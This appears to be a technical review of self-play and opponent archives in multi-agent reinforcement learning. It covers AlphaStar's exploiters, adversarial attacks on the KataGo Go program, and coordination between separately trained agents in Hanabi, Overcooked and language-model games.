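Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one map and only Protoss players. The ratings below are Elo ratings from games against a fixed set of test agents. A larger gap between two ratings means a higher expected win rate for the higher-rated agent. The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

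| Opponents in training | Rating | Worst result against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equal weights (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong but forgetful agent, which on average won only 46% of its games against its most difficult past version. Playing half of the training games against past versions raised that figure to 71%, but the agent's rating against the test agents rose by only 21 points, or about one or two extra wins per hundred games. Training only against past versions slowed learning considerably, however the researchers weighted those versions.

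The worst results are not directly comparable, because each agent faced its own past versions, and those of the plain self-play agent were probably stronger. The experiment also ran for only 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of the full run at the reported training speed. If main agents added a copy every 2 billion steps, as in the full league, the archive had only about five members by the end. Forgetting could matter more in a longer run.

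Exploiters made a much bigger difference to the rating. The baseline here is the agent that played half its games against its latest version and half against opponents chosen by PFSP.

| League | Main agent's rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares whole leagues by the expected result when each plays its own equilibrium mix of members. The researchers don't give worst results against past versions for the leagues with exploiters, so it is unclear whether exploiters also reduced forgetting.

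A gain of 284 points means winning between 67% and 76% of games against the agent without exploiters, according to the paper's two formulas. This probably overstates the benefit somewhat. The test agents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, which favoured a main agent that had practised against exploiters. Adding exploiters also takes more computing if the limit of 10 billion steps applied to each agent separately. Each rating comes from 11,000 games, so it is precise for the agents tested, but it doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

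Human data mattered even more. Without it, AlphaStar's rating was 149. Starting from the imitation network raised the rating to 1,020, adding a penalty for moving too far from that network raised it to 1,400, and rewarding the agent for following build orders from human games raised it to 1,540. The penalty works like a magnet in the poker experiments, with human play as the reference strategy. Much of the variety in the league therefore came from people, and the results don't show how well exploiters would work without such a starting point.

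### Strategies missing from the archive

An agent may never add a good strategy to its archive if it loses games while first learning that strategy. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, it does worse, so training steers it back to ground units. It would need thousands of well-chosen actions to discover that aircraft can win.

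An exploiter can reach such a strategy more easily because it starts from human play, which includes aircraft, and a main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents. It can commit fully to a surprise attack that would lose to any opponent who expected it. A main agent that did this would lose too many games against the rest of the league.

Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* describes a defence that AlphaStar learned. Players often wall off their base with buildings but leave a gap for their own units, and in one match AlphaStar plugged the gap with a single unit. Oriol Vinyals told the site that the tactic came from reinforcement learning in general but "especially" from the exploiters.

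Matches within the league show how different the exploiters were from the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter, and about 200 contained only main agents. The larger number of exploiters explains little of this difference. At the reported training speed, main agents made up at most about a third of the players, so up to 3% of all possible groups of three contained only main agents, but these groups accounted for less than 0.01% of the cycles. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, as the spinning-top account predicts for strong players, although they had also trained to do so.

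Throughout the run, the main exploiters also served as trained adversaries, which the Core War study lacked. They became less successful over time, and the main agents did better against held-out agents that followed 17 strategies chosen by the researchers. Both results suggest that the main agents became more robust. But each main exploiter restarted from the imitation network and trained for at most 4 billion steps, while the main agents kept improving. Later exploiters may therefore have failed because they were weaker players overall, even if the main agents still had weaknesses.

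AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the European server. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is when opponents play it repeatedly.

### The price of exploiters

Each of the 12 learning agents used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days. Nine of the agents were exploiters, so three quarters of the computing power went into agents that DeepMind never meant to use as players. The published comparisons don't show how strong the main agents would have become with all of it.

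Few other groups had the computing resources for this. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a smaller reimplementation of the league, found that a single exploiter training period of AlphaStar's length would take more than ten days at its scale. It changed the exploiters so that the league would regularly get new opponents about as strong as the main agent. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) also builds on AlphaStar's league and aims to train exploiters with less data.

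### Robots that train against past selves

Experiments with simulated robots show more simply what can go wrong when an agent trains against a single opponent. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained simulated robot arms for an air-hockey competition. One agent trained only against the organisers' standard opponent and beat it by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1. Another also trained against frozen copies of itself from earlier in training, and beat the standard opponent by only 6.1 to 0.2. When the two agents played each other, the one trained with self-play won by an average of 14.3 to 0.7.

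The self-play agent's archive held up to 25 opponents. Every 1,000 episodes it gained a new one, which replaced a random member once the archive was full. An opponent then had about an even chance of lasting another 17,000 episodes, so the archive held more recent versions than old ones. The experiment shows that varied opponents are much better than a single fixed one, but not how much the old copies helped, because no agent trained only against its latest self.

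*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) did make that comparison. In its simulation, three pursuers, drones with nets, have ten seconds to catch a fourth drone, the evader. With PFSP, each side played half of its episodes against the latest opponent and half against past ones, chosen with weights of (1 − x)², where x is a score that also reflects crashes and how long a chase lasts. The table shows how often the pursuers caught each evader in 10,000 episodes.

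| Pursuers' training opponent | Scripted evader | Evader trained against the latest pursuers | Evader trained with PFSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted evader | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Latest evader | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Latest and past evaders (PFSP) | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The PFSP pursuers had trained against versions of the PFSP evader, so their 88.4% in the last column doesn't measure how well they catch an unfamiliar opponent. The middle column is better evidence because its evader came from a separate run. The PFSP pursuers caught that evader 93.3% of the time, while the pursuers that had trained alongside it caught it only 50.9% of the time.

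The pursuers trained on the scripted evader caught the PFSP evader in 3.5% of episodes. The evader survived the full ten seconds in 11.9%, and in most of the rest the pursuers crashed. Training against past opponents may therefore have taught the drones to fly more safely in unfamiliar situations as well as to chase better.

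## Go programs that beat every past self and still lost to trained adversaries

The strongest Go programs play far better than any human or their own earlier versions. Researchers have still trained adversaries that beat them in most games, though these adversaries play ordinary Go at about a beginner's level.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Nothing is hidden, so a perfect player could always choose the same move in a given position and still be impossible to exploit. A program that keeps losing to one adversary with both colours must therefore be making mistakes, not just failing to randomise.

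### One network playing itself

KataGo, an open-source program, learns in much the same way as DeepMind's AlphaZero. Both have a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning, and both use it to search ahead before each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. KataGo needs only about 100 visits to play better than the best humans.

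During training, the program plays against itself. The network learns to suggest the moves the search preferred and to predict who won. Because the search plays better than the network alone, the network always has a slightly stronger player to imitate.

KataGo's old networks don't return as opponents, but their games stay in the training data for a while. As Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a program that has generated N rows of data trains on samples from the most recent m rows, where

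m = m₀ + (0.4/0.65) · m₀^0.35 · (N^0.65 − m₀^0.65)  and  m₀ = 250,000.

By June 2022, KataGo had generated 2.9 billion rows, and this window held 68 million of them, or about 2%. The method is therefore closer to training against the latest self than to fictitious play. Recorded games can help the network retain what it learned from old positions, but they can't exploit its new mistakes as a live opponent could.

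### An opponent trained for one target

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained a new program solely to beat it. They changed the usual training method in three ways:

- The adversary plays only against the frozen program and learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
- When the adversary looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query the network but can't see its internal weights.
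- The adversary first faces an early, weak version of KataGo without search. As it starts to win, it moves on to later versions and then to more search.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against KataGo with that rule added.

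The new adversary learned the cyclic attack, which is named after a ring of stones, not rock-paper-scissors. The adversary places a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary gradually encircles from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until just before it loses the ring.

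This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo's exploitability at this setting was therefore at least about 0.95, close to the figure for OpenAI Five. Training the adversary took 10% to 14% as much computing as training KataGo, depending on the estimate, and a version with about half as much training won 94% of its games.

Yet one of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the adversary. After more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, the adversary ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So amateurs beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. The simplified spinning-top model rules out such a cycle between different levels of skill. Cycles may still be rare among strong players, but that does little to protect them against a weak player who has found the right trick.

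Wang and colleagues cite a separate study in which adversaries also beat a replica of AlphaZero, winning 90% of games when it played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

### The same blind spot in separate programs

Wang and colleagues then tested their adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was at a disadvantage because it still predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network.

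People transferred the attack to other programs more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits without computer help. He also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server. Others used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. These programs therefore share a general weakness in judging rings, but the details that an adversary exploits differ from one program to the next.

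All these programs probably used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that such networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, an architecture that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from its own games and played at about the level of a top human professional.

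The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. A small convolutional program trained from scratch for comparison was also highly vulnerable to the retrained adversary. In both new programs, the weakness appeared early and grew as they became stronger at ordinary Go.

The transformer also lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying a difficult opening called the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo had misplayed this opening too, until Wu added positions from it to KataGo's training. Tony Wang, one of the researchers who found the cyclic attack, has suggested that similar training methods may lead Go programs to learn similar rules of thumb, with the same flaws.

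The runs were separate but not fully independent, because the transformer used KataGo's board features, output layers and most of its training settings. Human players learn to handle rings easily, so the mistake isn't inherent to Go. A likely cause is that programs rarely meet dangerous rings in self-play, but the experiments don't rule out other features that the programs share.

Champions from separate Core War runs may converge on similar behaviour because they have found a good general strategy, or because they have all failed to learn a defence against the same attack. Testing them against held-out opponents can't distinguish these explanations if none of those opponents uses that attack. Similarly, testing KataGo against other strong Go programs would not have revealed its problem with rings.

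An archive of KataGo's past selves probably wouldn't have revealed this weakness either, because those versions had no incentive to build such traps. This is an inference, since nobody in these studies trained KataGo against such an archive. Some early versions did resist the later cyclic attack better, but apparently only because they made more unnecessary defensive moves.

### Adding known attacks to KataGo's training

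In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-picked positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after more training against the defended versions, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still used a cyclic attack, in a slightly different form.

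Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions of KataGo. Against the December 2023 version, they found another cyclic attack and a new kind, which they call the gift attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so the adversary can rescue a group that had seemed dead.

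Wu added positions from both attacks to the program's training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack's from 91% to zero at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary against the new version for the equivalent of 293 days on one graphics processor. The adversary learned to build a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Pelrine used the same idea to beat the December version on his third attempt.

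### Nine rounds against earlier attackers

Tseng and colleagues also tried a defence that works like an archive of attackers. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the improved KataGo.

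KataGo played new games against only the latest attacker, but its training data still included games against all the earlier ones. This was an unintended result of the large data window, though Tseng and colleagues think it helped KataGo retain its defences. By the end of training, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained on when it used a moderate amount of search.

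KataGo did much worse against new attackers. The ninth attacker, which it never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The researchers also trained two attackers without using the intermediate versions of KataGo. One leaves many of its own stones open to capture (in atari) and the other stalls by passing on its first few moves, but both still built rings. The table compares the new attacks on both defences and shows each attacker's total training as a share of the computing used to train its target.

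| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | Attacker's wins with more search | Attacker's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | Falls sharply above 1,024 | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
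| Nine rounds | Atari | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Stalling | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 9% |

The repeated training gave KataGo some protection against attacks it hadn't met. The cyclic attacker trained against the December 2023 version was not used in the nine rounds, so it serves as a held-out test. KataGo got better at resisting it over the first four rounds and then stopped improving. After the ninth round, this attacker won 5% of games. The defence worked against some unfamiliar cyclic attacks but not others, whereas a human who understands one such attack can stop nearly all of them the same way.

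The attackers may have been too similar for KataGo to learn a general defence. Each started from the previous one, and all nine built rings, whereas AlphaStar's main exploiters started afresh each time to encourage different attacks. Three of the nine also did badly against the version of KataGo they were meant to beat, so KataGo faced weak opponents in the next rounds of defence. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them, which limited how many the researchers could collect.

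The experiment doesn't show how much the older attackers helped, because no comparison run left out their games. The attackers kept no data from earlier rounds, yet they could usually still beat the older versions of KataGo. The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The original won 66% of games against the final defended version at 4,096 visits, although both were still far stronger than any human.

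### How much search and training could still help

According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, nobody explicitly designed these programs to be robust. They were trained to win games against themselves, and KataGo's main training run devoted well under 1% of its games to known attacks. Its failures are therefore weak evidence about a program trained from the start to be hard to exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods such as Policy Space Response Oracles and the regularised learning used in DeepNash, but they didn't test either. They also suggest finding ways to train attackers with less compute, so that a program could learn from many more of them.

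More search helps KataGo against the adversary, but less than it does in ordinary play. The original adversary's win rate fell from 97% at 4,096 visits to 72% at 10 million, where KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo therefore gained about 460 Elo points from eleven doublings of search, or about 40 per doubling. Wang and colleagues estimate that 50 times as much search adds about 834 points in games between KataGo networks, which is nearly 150 per doubling. The comparison is rough, partly because the result at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games. But even with a billion visits, KataGo didn't find the right move in any of five positions from games it had lost.

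Extra search was a much better defense after the nine rounds of training. As the table shows, the atari and stalling attacks almost stopped working at 4,096 visits, and training them further against KataGo no longer made them stronger. The ninth attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so the weakness remained, but attacks that work against deep search had become harder to find.

Apparently no one has published an adversarial test of a KataGo version newer than May 2024. Larger and stronger KataGo networks began to come out that month, and Wu has known about the larger-ring attack since the study came out. Current versions may well resist the published attacks. In the earlier tests, however, new attacks succeeded against versions that resisted old ones, so there is no good evidence that the underlying weakness is gone.

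Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo in July 2026, but his win doesn't settle the question. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presents it as the first such win. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, explains that Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin opened with the Flying Dagger to leave less room for a comeback, then protected his lead and won by 4.5 points. The report describes careful, ordinary play and doesn't mention a cyclic attack.

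## Hanabi and Overcooked, where separate runs diverge

In a common-interest game, all players receive the same score, so nobody gains from another's mistakes. Even so, agents often play well with their own training partners and badly with agents from other training runs.

In the smallest example, two players each choose one of two levers without talking. They score 1 if they choose the same lever and 0 otherwise. "Always left" and "always right" are equally good conventions, meaning arbitrary choices that work as long as everyone shares them. If each training run settles on one at random, pairs of agents from the same run always score 1, but pairs from different runs average 0.5. With ten equal levers, the average across runs would be 0.1.

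Researchers call an agent's result with its own training partner its self-play score, and its result with partners from other runs its cross-play score. For two runs A and B, each with a policy for both seats,

cross-play(A, B) = ½ · [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)],

where J is the average score of a pair and the subscripts show who sits where. A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores means that agents rely on conventions their new partners don't share.

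### Why one lineage holds one convention

The lever game becomes zero-sum if the first player scores when the levers match and the second scores when they differ. If both have always chosen left, the second player now does better with right, and once the second has chosen right often enough, so does the first. Under fictitious play, both players' histories of choices approach an even split between left and right.

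In the common-interest game, if every past agent chose the left lever, left is also the next agent's best response. After 100 rounds the archive holds 100 copies of the same choice, so training with the whole archive gives exactly the same result as training with only the latest agent.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difference in larger games. A competitive agent keeps meeting new situations because it earns rewards for exploiting its opponent. Once two cooperating agents find an equilibrium, neither gains by exploring alone, so they stop meeting new situations.

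Combining equilibrium strategies from different runs can therefore lose the whole score here, although it is harmless in two-player zero-sum games. Core War champions from separate runs came to behave somewhat alike, but nothing in the lever game favours one convention over the other.

### Rewards lost when runs mix

Lanctot and colleagues measured this problem before they tested their archive method, Policy Space Response Oracles, on poker. They trained pairs of agents several times with different random seeds, then recorded the combined reward of every pairing in a table. The diagonal shows agents that learned together, and the other cells pair agents from different runs. If D is the average reward on the diagonal and O the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is (D − O)/D. They call the effect joint policy correlation.

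The main test was laser tag, in which a player earns a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. The last column shows the loss after a parallel version of the archive method trained each agent against a mix of earlier policies from its own run.

| Game | Reward, same run | Reward, different runs | Loss | Loss with the archive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
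| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | None |

In the path game, both players score only when both have reached their destinations, yet agents from separate runs played together almost as well as agents from the same run. Shared rewards alone therefore don't cause the problem, which arises when success depends on how the players' choices fit together.

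The archive method helped a lot in laser tag, even though all the earlier policies came from a single run. The loss on the largest map fell to 24.6% with three levels of training, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. But laser tag is partly competitive, so a run's history can contain several ways of playing. The result doesn't carry over to games where partners only need to coordinate.

### Hints that mean different things

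Hanabi is a purely cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They play cards of five colours in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and the game ends early after three mistakes. A player can use a turn and a limited resource to give a hint, such as pointing out all of a partner's blue cards. Players can also agree that a hint means something else, such as "play your newest card", which makes many conventions possible.

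In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

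Their remedy, Other-Play, randomly relabels the colours for each player during training. An agent can't give blue a special meaning if its partner may see blue as red. This raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable. Agents could still agree on conventions that treat all colours alike, such as using any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

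Other-Play sometimes accepts a lower self-play score so that its agents can coordinate with partners they haven't trained with. Suppose two players get a reward only if they choose the same lever, and the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for a tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so agents from different runs match a ninth of the time. Other-Play agents choose the tenth because it is the only lever that players can identify without agreeing beforehand, so every pair scores 0.9.

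Twenty members of a board game club also played Hanabi with two of the programs. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a published self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed, so good cross-play between near-identical programs doesn't guarantee good play with people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues have since built test partners from a large collection of human Hanabi games (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025), which makes this kind of check easier.

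Cross-play may be a better substitute for testing with agents that other teams write from the same description. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 versions of Other-Play for the cooperative game Yokai. The versions differed in details such as the network design and learning schedule. Agents averaged 4.89 points when paired within a version and 4.85 when paired across versions. The study covers only one game and one method.

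### An archive of partners in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues also tried a method very close to the Core War one. They started with an agent that played at random and trained each new agent with all of its predecessors. The fifth agent in each run scored 7.22 when paired with itself and 2.04 when paired with fifth agents from other runs.

When each agent trained only with its immediate predecessor, the corresponding scores were 7.27 and 6.14. There were only three runs of each kind, and the latest-only agents' cross-play score dropped to 2.08 at the next level, so these results don't show that the archive did harm. None of these agents learned to play Hanabi well. But the archive showed no sign of preventing clashes between runs, and each lineage took several days to train.

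Training several agents together didn't remove the clashes between separate runs either. Two groups of four agents scored about 23.5 points within a group and about 20 across groups. The groups used colour hints in very different ways, and still scored well with each other mainly because they rarely gave colour hints.

### Fictitious Co-Play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) combined past selves with partners from separate runs. They tested this method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), in a version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. They receive the same reward for each delivery. One of the five kitchens is a ring, where the cooks block each other unless they both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise.

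FCP has two stages:

1. It trains 32 self-play agents separately, changing only the random seed. It keeps three frozen copies, or checkpoints, of each: untrained, half as good as the final version, and fully trained.
2. It trains a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 copies. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

A repeated lever game shows what such training can teach. Over ten rounds with a partner that always chooses the same lever, an agent that also has a fixed choice scores 5 on average. An agent that has trained with partners fixed on each lever can learn to copy its partner's last choice, and scores 9.5. But training with frozen partners doesn't prepare it to play with another copier. If two copiers start on different levers, they swap levers every round and never match.

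Strouse and colleagues compared FCP with ordinary self-play, training with a model that imitates humans, and population play, in which 32 agents train together. They tested each method with three kinds of new partner: a model that imitates human players, a varied set of self-play agents, and untrained agents. FCP did best with all three. Population play uses as many agents as FCP, but agents that train together tend to adopt the same convention, so a population in a cooperative game needs members from separate runs.

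The results with 114 people were similar. Teams of a person and an FCP agent made significantly more deliveries than teams with any of the alternatives, and people preferred FCP agents as partners. People often stood still, which fully trained self-play agents rarely do, and used both pots about equally. The FCP agents did too, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

### What checkpoints and seeds each contribute

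Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained copies to see which partners mattered. They also varied the partners' network designs. The table shows average deliveries per game across the five kitchens.

| Partners in training | With the imitation of a human | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Final versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
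| All checkpoints, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Final versions only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Without the past checkpoints, FCP's score with the imitation of a human fell by more than half, and it also did significantly worse with real people. Reducing the number of seeds lowered the score less. With all three checkpoints, 4 seeds gave 8.4 deliveries, 8 gave 9.1, 16 gave 10.2, 32 gave 10.6 and 128 gave 10.8.

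The checkpoints help by adding variety, not just more partners. Training with 12 partners (three checkpoints from each of four seeds) gave 8.4 deliveries, while training with 32 fully trained partners gave only 4.7.

But this variety is mostly in skill. An untrained agent has no convention, so any random program could replace it. If a half-trained agent has a convention yet, it is probably the one it will have when fully trained. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of untrained partners from that of half-trained ones, so it doesn't show how much the agents' history contributes.

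Seeds may have had a smaller effect partly because these kitchens allow few conventions. If runs in the ring choose each direction equally often, four of them have an 87.5% chance of including both. One run can include only one direction, however many checkpoints the experimenter keeps. Strouse and colleagues didn't test a single seed with its checkpoints, which would have been the closest match to an archive from one lineage. In a game with ten equally likely conventions, four seeds would miss at least six, while 32 seeds would miss about 0.3 on average. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) also reports a strong correlation between population size and results with unfamiliar partners.

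Training partners that vary in seed and skill can still leave out ordinary kinds of partner. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with partners that do only part of the work in Overcooked. One partner filled the pot but never started it or served soup. With this partner, a self-play agent fetched an average of 22 dishes per game but served nothing because it never started the pot. An FCP agent also served nothing. When the partner started the pot as well, the self-play agent served 5.6 soups per game and the FCP agent served 3.0. An agent trained with a population whose members were designed to differ more meaningfully served 8.1.

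### A single run that avoids conventions

The newest results show that separate self-play runs can sometimes work together without an archive or a population. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary self-play with PPO, but with a larger bonus for keeping actions random. After training, each agent always takes its most probable action. The same kind of bonus made PPO agents harder to exploit in the poker experiments.

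The table shows their Hanabi scores out of 25. The larger bonus had a weight of 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Small bonus (0.01), same run | Small bonus, different runs | Larger bonus, same run | Larger bonus, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

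With two players, the gap between runs almost disappeared. The cross-play score of 24.45 beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a specialised method. For comparison, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a cross-play score of 17.36 for Other-Play with three players.

In the two-lever game, let α be the weight of the bonus, and suppose one player chooses left with probability ½ + ε, where ε is small. The other player's best response is then to choose left with probability about ½ + ε/(2α). If α is below 0.5, the second player's preference is larger than the first's, so a chance preference grows into a convention. If α is above 0.5, the preference fades and both players keep choosing at random. Forkel and colleagues proved that in any cooperative game of this type, a large enough bonus makes an idealised version of training reach the same joint strategy from any starting point.

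In the two-lever game, that strategy scores only 0.5 with everyone. The bonus prevents clashes but can't create an agreement, so it helps only when the game offers a good way to play without one. Suppose two options each score 2 if both players choose the same one and −2 if they choose different ones, while a third option scores 1 whatever the partner does. Self-play with a small bonus settles on one of the two risky options, so agents from different runs average zero when paired. With a large bonus, every run settles on the safe option.

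The bonus doesn't always lead agents to a safe option when one exists. With nine levers that give a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.9, players who choose almost at random still do slightly better by choosing one of the nine. A large bonus therefore makes the 0.9 lever the least likely choice, and agents miss the solution that Other-Play finds. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between runs only with a bonus so large that the agents hardly learned to play.

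Results in Overcooked also seem to depend on the size of the bonus. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found very low cross-play scores in two of the harder kitchens, even with what it calls high entropy. Forkel and colleagues point out that this and other earlier Overcooked studies used bonus weights of at most 0.1. In their own experiments, cross-play could keep improving up to 0.5.

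### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Jha and colleagues trained a single agent through self-play but changed the kitchen in every game. A sequence of moves that works in one kitchen fails in another, so the agent has to learn more general habits, such as getting out of its partner's way. They tested the agent with 80 people in two kitchens that were not used in training.

The agent scored significantly higher than FCP, although FCP had trained in those kitchens. E3T, another self-play method, scored higher still. It makes one partner's actions partly random during training and learns to predict what the partner will do. But people rated the agent trained in many kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. Each method had 3 billion training steps. If that included FCP's partners, they had far less training than in the original study, where each of the 32 trained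 for a billion steps.

However, varied kitchens don't stop conventions from forming. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, placed two agents on a grid with two goals, where they score only if they meet at the same goal, much like the lever game. A self-play agent trained with many goal positions handled new positions well but did worse with a new partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, it scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with a population.

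Zhang and colleagues built that population from separate self-play runs across many environments and, like FCP, kept early, middle and late checkpoints. In Overcooked tests with 73 people as partners, their agent outscored both FCP and the single-run agent. Some of its advantage came from learning to predict the next state of the game, since cross-play scores fell noticeably without this. Still, adding a population seems to help more than varying the kitchens alone.

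### Language models as partners

Language models can play from a written description, without training on the game. *Digital Red Queen* asked whether using the same language model makes separate runs alike. In cooperative games, shared habits would help if they gave agents the same conventions.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi. When two different models played together, their score reliably fell between the scores each got when playing with itself. Many separately trained agents, by contrast, fail almost completely when paired. One possible reason for the difference is that the language models learned from similar text and take hints more literally.

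Shared text helps less when a signal has no obvious meaning. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. Without an agreement about what the light means, showing the animal is the best choice and guarantees 5 points.

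Most pairs averaged well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as meaning a dog. More capable models weren't reliably better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually showed the animal, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always switched on the light, whichever animal it saw. GPT-5.6 Sol also showed the animal far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

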